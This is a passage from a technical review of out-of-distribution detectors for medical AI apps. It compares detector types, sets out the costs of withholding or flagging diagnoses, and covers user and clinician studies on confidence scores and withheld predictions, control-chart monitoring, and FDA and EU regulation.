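A Mahalanobis detector with a shared covariance can cope with a few small classes if the whole dataset is large compared with the number of features, but a Gram detector needs many examples in every class. If both the classes and the dataset are small, as in the methylation study, a detector that uses nearest neighbours or one direction per class may be safer.

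Memory is rarely a reason to reject a Mahalanobis detector. For the last 1,024 features of the skin model, it needs about 4 megabytes in single precision. A Gram detector with row sums and ten orders needs about 0.6 megabytes for the same layer, and a nearest-neighbour detector with 8,000 training images needs about 33 megabytes. However, the Gram detector usually takes longer to run because it works with every position in every layer.

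The choice between the remaining detectors should then depend on which OOD inputs are expected. In a skin app, users are likely to upload photos of plain skin by mistake, and the Gram detector was clearly better at catching these. If users are more likely to upload unrelated photographs, the Mahalanobis detector has performed better. For covariate shift between clinics, neither has performed well enough to choose without testing it on images from another clinic.

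| Detector | Access to the classifier | Training data | Memory and time | Evidence by kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Inner layers; gradients optional | Many examples overall, or shrinkage | Moderate memory, fast | Good on unrelated inputs; weak on plain skin and unknown lesions |
| Gram | Inner layers | Many examples in every class | Little memory with row sums, slower | Good on unrelated inputs and stained tissue, fair on plain skin; weak on unknown lesions |
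| Nearest neighbours | One inner layer | Can work with small classes | Stores every training example | Good on DNA methylation and brain scans; weak on surgical video |
| ViM | Last hidden layer and logits | Many examples overall | Moderate memory, fast | Good on brain scans, fair on surgical video; weak on tissue |
| Ensemble | Trains several classifiers | Same as the classifier | Runs every copy | Weak on colour charts; also reacts to doubtful diagnoses |
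| Reconstruction model | None | Enough to train a second network | Slow with diffusion models | Less affected by the colour of artifacts |
| Distance on pretrained features | None | Enough for the chosen distance | Runs a second, large network | Hard to test on public images |
| COMBOOD | Last hidden layer and all activation layers | Few features for the Mahalanobis part | Stores every training example | Good on everyday photographs; no medical tests |

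## Acting on a flagged input

When a detector flags an input, the app can withhold the diagnosis, ask for a new recording, refer the patient to a clinician, or show the diagnosis with a warning. Each response can harm a patient in a different way.

| Response | Inputs it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the diagnosis | Faces, traffic noise and other inputs without a correct diagnosis | A patient with a real disease gets no answer and may take that as good news |
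| Ask for a new recording | Blurred pictures, plain skin, a badly placed microphone | The user tries again until an unsuitable input gets through |
| Refer to a clinician | Unknown diseases, unfamiliar devices or patients | Cost and delay, often because of a false alarm |
| Show the diagnosis with a warning | Ordinary inputs that the detector flagged by mistake | The user acts on a wrong diagnosis despite the warning |

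The detector's score does not show which row applies, because a face and a rare tumour can get the same score. Simple checks of brightness, sharpness or loudness could identify some bad recordings, so the app can tell the user what to correct.

### The cost of each response

Withholding an answer does least harm when another input will arrive soon. Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues used a Mahalanobis detector to reject bad scans before a surgical robot could use them to estimate its distance from the retina (*Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery*, 2023). The probe takes about 700 one-line scans a second and the detector scores ten at a time, so one rejection delays the next estimate by about 14 milliseconds. In contrast, a patient who gets no answer about a mole may wait weeks for an appointment.

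In a test on scans from a pig's eye, the average distance error stayed almost constant even when Jungo and colleagues corrupted 90% of the scans. They rejected exactly as many scans as they had corrupted, which made the test easier than real surgery, where nobody would know that number. Four of the other scores they tried, including the network's own uncertainty, led to larger errors than using every scan, so a poor detector can be worse than none.

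Asking for a new recording works if the user can correct the problem, but each attempt gives an unsuitable input another chance to pass the detector. Park and colleagues' Gram detector caught about 26% of the ISIC 2017 images. If a user's camera produced similar images and each attempt were independent, the user would have a 93% chance of getting a diagnosis within two attempts and 98% within three. Pictures from one camera tend to get similar scores, so the real chances would be lower. An app could avoid the problem by referring the user to a clinician after the second rejection.

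Whether a referral is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong diagnosis is. Roy and Ren's penalties, one point for a wrong answer and half a point for a needlessly withheld one, give a rough estimate. Let q be the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD, and suppose the classifier is right on 92% of the others. The average costs per flagged input are

showing the diagnosis: q + 0.08(1 − q)

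withholding it: 0.5(1 − q)

Withholding the diagnosis has a lower average penalty than showing it when q is above about 30%. If OOD inputs are rare, q can easily be lower than that. But if the penalty for a wrong diagnosis is ten points, as it might be for a missed melanoma, the average penalty is at least 0.8 points for showing the diagnosis and at most 0.5 for withholding it, so withholding is better even if every alarm is false. Roy and Ren describe their penalties as simplifications, so a developer should set new ones with clinicians.

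A referral also helps only if the patient can see a clinician. Park and colleagues note that phone health apps are partly meant for people who are uninsured or live far from a hospital. These users may be unable to follow advice to see a doctor.

### Patients missing from the training data

Some patients will get more refusals than others. If the training images showed only pale skin, for example, the detector might reject good photographs of darker skin. Park and colleagues warn of this, although the measured differences between skin tones were mixed.

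If a detector rejects 3% of ordinary images from 90% of patients and 23% from the other 10%, the smaller group receives almost half of the rejections. Retaking the photograph will seldom help these patients, because their skin will still differ just as much from the training images.

Raising the threshold for the smaller group would equalise refusal rates, but it could expose those patients to more wrong diagnoses. The developer should first measure the classifier's accuracy on the rejected images. If accuracy is good, the detector is too strict for this group. If it is poor, the classifier needs more training data from such patients. Until it has been retrained, the app should offer them another route to a diagnosis.

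Park and colleagues suggest that developers use rejections of well-made recordings to find such gaps. To do this, developers need to record rejections and, with the users' consent, enough information to compare groups. Otherwise, they will see only the inputs that the detector accepted.

### The confidence score

Park and colleagues converted the detector's score into a number from 0 to 100 that the app shows next to the diagnosis. They call it a confidence score, and high values mean that the input resembles the training data. They describe the conversion only in words, but one reading of it is

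C = 100 − 10 · (s − m)/(τ − m) if s ≤ τ

C = 90 − 90 · (s − τ)/(τ − m) if s > τ, with negative results set to 0

where s is the detector's score, m is the lowest score among in-distribution inputs and τ is the threshold that accepts 95% of them. Accepted inputs therefore get 90 to 100, and flagged ones get less than 90.

If the lowest detector score is 10 and the threshold is 30, a detector score of 20 becomes a confidence score of 95, a score of 40 becomes 45 and a score of 55 becomes 0. One extra unit of the detector's score lowers the confidence score by 0.5 points below the threshold and by 4.5 points above it, so small differences between flagged inputs look large to the user.

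The lower part of the scale also depends on the single lowest-scoring in-distribution input. If that input's score were 20 instead of 10, an input with a score of 35 would get a confidence score of 45 instead of 67.5, even with the same threshold. A low percentile would be a more stable choice for m.

The confidence score is not the probability that the diagnosis is right. A photograph of an ordinary mole can get a score of 99 even if the classifier calls it a melanoma. With the Mahalanobis detector, more than half of the Stethoscope recordings would have scored 90 or above, although the classifier labelled only about 2% of the set correctly.

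The score is also not the probability that the input is in-distribution, which depends in part on how often users send OOD inputs. Its name makes both misunderstandings easy. Park and colleagues' interface showed the result "malignant" next to a score of 99.7, although a note explained that the score described how well the system understood the input. A label such as "similarity to training images" might be clearer, but Park and colleagues did not compare names.

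### How users responded to the score

To test the score, Park and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants received $3 for a 15-minute survey. The researchers report 192 participants but list 155 men and 67 women, which adds up to 222, and they do not explain the difference.

Each participant saw 24 hypothetical scenarios with simulated results for skin images, lung sounds or motion data. The results were positive or negative, the inputs were familiar or unfamiliar, and each case appeared with and without the confidence score. The interface always showed the model's accuracy as 90%. Participants rated how much they trusted each result, from "not at all" to "extremely", and said whether they would see a doctor after getting it. The paper calls the second answer a medical decision.

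The table lists the effect size r for the difference between answers given with and without the score. An r of 0 means there is no consistent difference. By the usual convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

| Scenarios | Effect on trust | Effect on seeing a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.393 | 0.178 |
| Familiar inputs with high scores | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Unfamiliar inputs with low scores | 0.317 | 0.158 |
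| Positive results | 0.394 | 0.258 |
| Negative results | 0.393 | 0.100 |
| Images | 0.436 | 0.225 |
| Sounds | 0.384 | 0.173 |
| Motion data | 0.361 | 0.133 |

The score affected trust more than decisions, and its effect was largest for images. Park and colleagues suspect that images are more intuitive than graphs of motion. Participants also picked which of five inputs would get high scores. Their choices overlapped with the correct ones by 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for motion data, where 1 is a perfect match.

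The direction of the effects is less clear than their size. Park and colleagues write that high scores raised trust and low scores lowered it. These opposite changes should largely have cancelled out in a test on all scenarios together, yet the overall effect of 0.393 is about midway between the two separate effects. The team may have reversed the sign for low-score scenarios before combining them, but the paper does not describe this step. If they did not, trust must have changed in the same direction in both groups, which would contradict their account.

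The statistical test also seems to treat several answers from one person as independent. With one pair of answers from each of 192 people, the test statistic could not exceed 192 × 193/2 = 18,528, but the paper reports 529,950 for trust. The team must have pooled the 12 pairs from each participant. This makes the p-values too small, which matters most for the weakest results, such as the effect of the score on decisions about motion data (p = 0.019).

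The survey cannot show whether the score leads to better health decisions. Park and colleagues point out that the participants knew the data were not their own and that their choices had no consequences. The survey also did not record whether seeing a doctor would have been the right choice. A low score means that the result is unreliable, not that it is negative, so someone who ignores a positive result because of a low score may still have melanoma. Because the scores were high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones, the survey did not test how users would respond to a detector's mistakes.

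### How clinicians responded to withheld predictions

A later experiment tested what clinicians do when a system withholds its answer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians in nine US states read cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. They had to decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

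Jabbour and colleagues had each clinician treat three cases without AI, then six with predictions from a model. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions. For the other 134, the system hid predictions that might mislead them and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. These clinicians first had to confirm that they understood the message.

Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to hide by looking at the true diagnoses, not by using an OOD detector. They hid every wrong prediction and some correct ones. About 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. The table shows the clinicians' decisions on the affected conditions.

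| Clinicians' decisions | Without AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI. But clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, 11 percentage points more than without AI. That increase was statistically significant, whereas the difference in overall accuracy (55% compared with 62%) was not.

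Some of the change from working without AI could be due to case order, since the cases without AI always came first. The comparison between the two randomised groups avoids this problem and shows that hiding the predictions reduced overtreatment but not missed treatments.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, and may also have focused on the conditions for which they could still see a prediction. The first explanation might apply to a skin app that withholds its only diagnosis, but the second would not. The app could therefore display a message that disease has not been ruled out, although the confirmation step in this study did not prevent the problem.

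Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

A real detector would also withhold many more correct predictions than this system did. On familiar skin images, for example, most false alarms would probably hide a correct diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues did not test showing predictions with a warning, so we cannot conclude from their experiment whether that is safer than withholding them.

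### Monitoring a stream of inputs

A clinic can also use detector scores to find changes that affect many patients, such as a new scanner. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, tested this with control charts, which factories use to detect changes in production. The team included scientists from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

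The simplest chart raises an alarm when a value lies more than three standard deviations from its normal mean. It works well for sudden large changes but is slow to detect small lasting ones. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up small deviations from day to day:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − μ − k)

Here x_i is the average score on day i, μ is its normal mean and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h, commonly four standard deviations. A second sum detects downward changes in the same way.

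Suppose the daily average rises by one standard deviation and stays there. With the usual settings, CUSUM adds half a standard deviation per day on average and passes the limit after about nine days. The three-sigma chart has a 2.3% chance of an upward alarm each day, so it would take about 44 days on average to raise one.

Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images per day. The share of OOD images was 0–1% for the first 30 days and higher from day 31. They measured how similar each image's features were to those of the average training image. They also tried a Mahalanobis distance, which did slightly worse.

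| Expected images | OOD images from day 31 | OOD images caught individually | Ordinary images accepted | CUSUM result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices seen from above or below | 3–5% slices from other angles | 98.5% | 88.4% | Alarm two days after the change |
| Chest X-rays | 2–4% other kinds of scan | 98.4% | 99.1% | Alarm on the day of the change |
| Adult chest X-rays | 3–5% children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 85.1% | Quick alarm, but also false alarms before the change |

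The three-sigma chart first raised an alarm on day 34 in the CT test, and most later days stayed within its limits. It also did worse than CUSUM on chest X-rays. The comparison may have been unfair, because the chart's limits seem to come from the variation between single images. An average of 100 independent images varies only a tenth as much, so such limits would be far too wide for daily averages.

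The children's X-rays show why a chart can be useful even when individual alarms are not. On a day with four children among 100 patients, the detector would flag about three of the children and 14 of the adults. A radiographer who checked all 17 would soon lose patience, because most would be false alarms. A chart can be set off only by a change in the average, and not by the usual 14 or 15 false alarms. Even so, the chart gave some false alarms of its own before day 31.

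A chart of the daily average score may reveal some label shifts, which a detector cannot find in single images. If melanomas usually score higher than moles, a rise in the share of melanomas will raise the average even though each image resembles the training data.

Different patients, a new device or a change in image processing could each cause an alarm, and the alarm does not identify which. It also does not show that the classifier has become less accurate. The clinic would have to look for recent changes and compare a sample of the classifier's answers with confirmed diagnoses. Zamzmi and colleagues did not test any corrective action and have not yet tried the method on real images in the order a hospital received them.

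### Rules in the United States and the European Union

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what information makers should submit before selling an AI device and how they should manage the device afterwards. It covers labelling, risk assessment, validation and monitoring performance in use. The guidance is not binding, and makers can choose another approach that satisfies the law, so it does not require an OOD detector. However, a detector and a control chart could form part of a maker's plan.

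The draft also discusses collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. For a device with a detector, the refusal rate in each group would be useful evidence, because patients whose inputs are refused do not benefit from the classifier's accuracy.

The guidance was still a draft in early October 2026. FDA had put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the final version is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

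FDA's final guidance on changes that a maker plans in advance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that the agency reviews together with the device. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, an authorised plan lets the maker update the AI without a new application for each covered change. A maker that expects to retrain a skin classifier on images from new cameras, or to reset its detector's threshold, could try to include those steps in its plan.

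In August 2026, FDA (2026) also asked for comments on a discussion paper about regulating medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no current expectations. The discussion paper does not directly concern the skin, lung and Parkinson's models, because they are classifiers, not generative systems.

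In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires makers to run a surveillance system for each device after sale, in proportion to its risk. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Article 13 requires instructions that specify the input data where appropriate, and Article 15 requires resilience to errors and faults. Under Article 72, makers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime.

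Article 26 also gives duties to organisations that use such systems. A clinic that controls the input data must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. An OOD detector could help a clinic notice unsuitable inputs, though these articles do not require one. Later amendments may affect when and how the Act applies to medical devices, so makers and clinics need to check the version in force.
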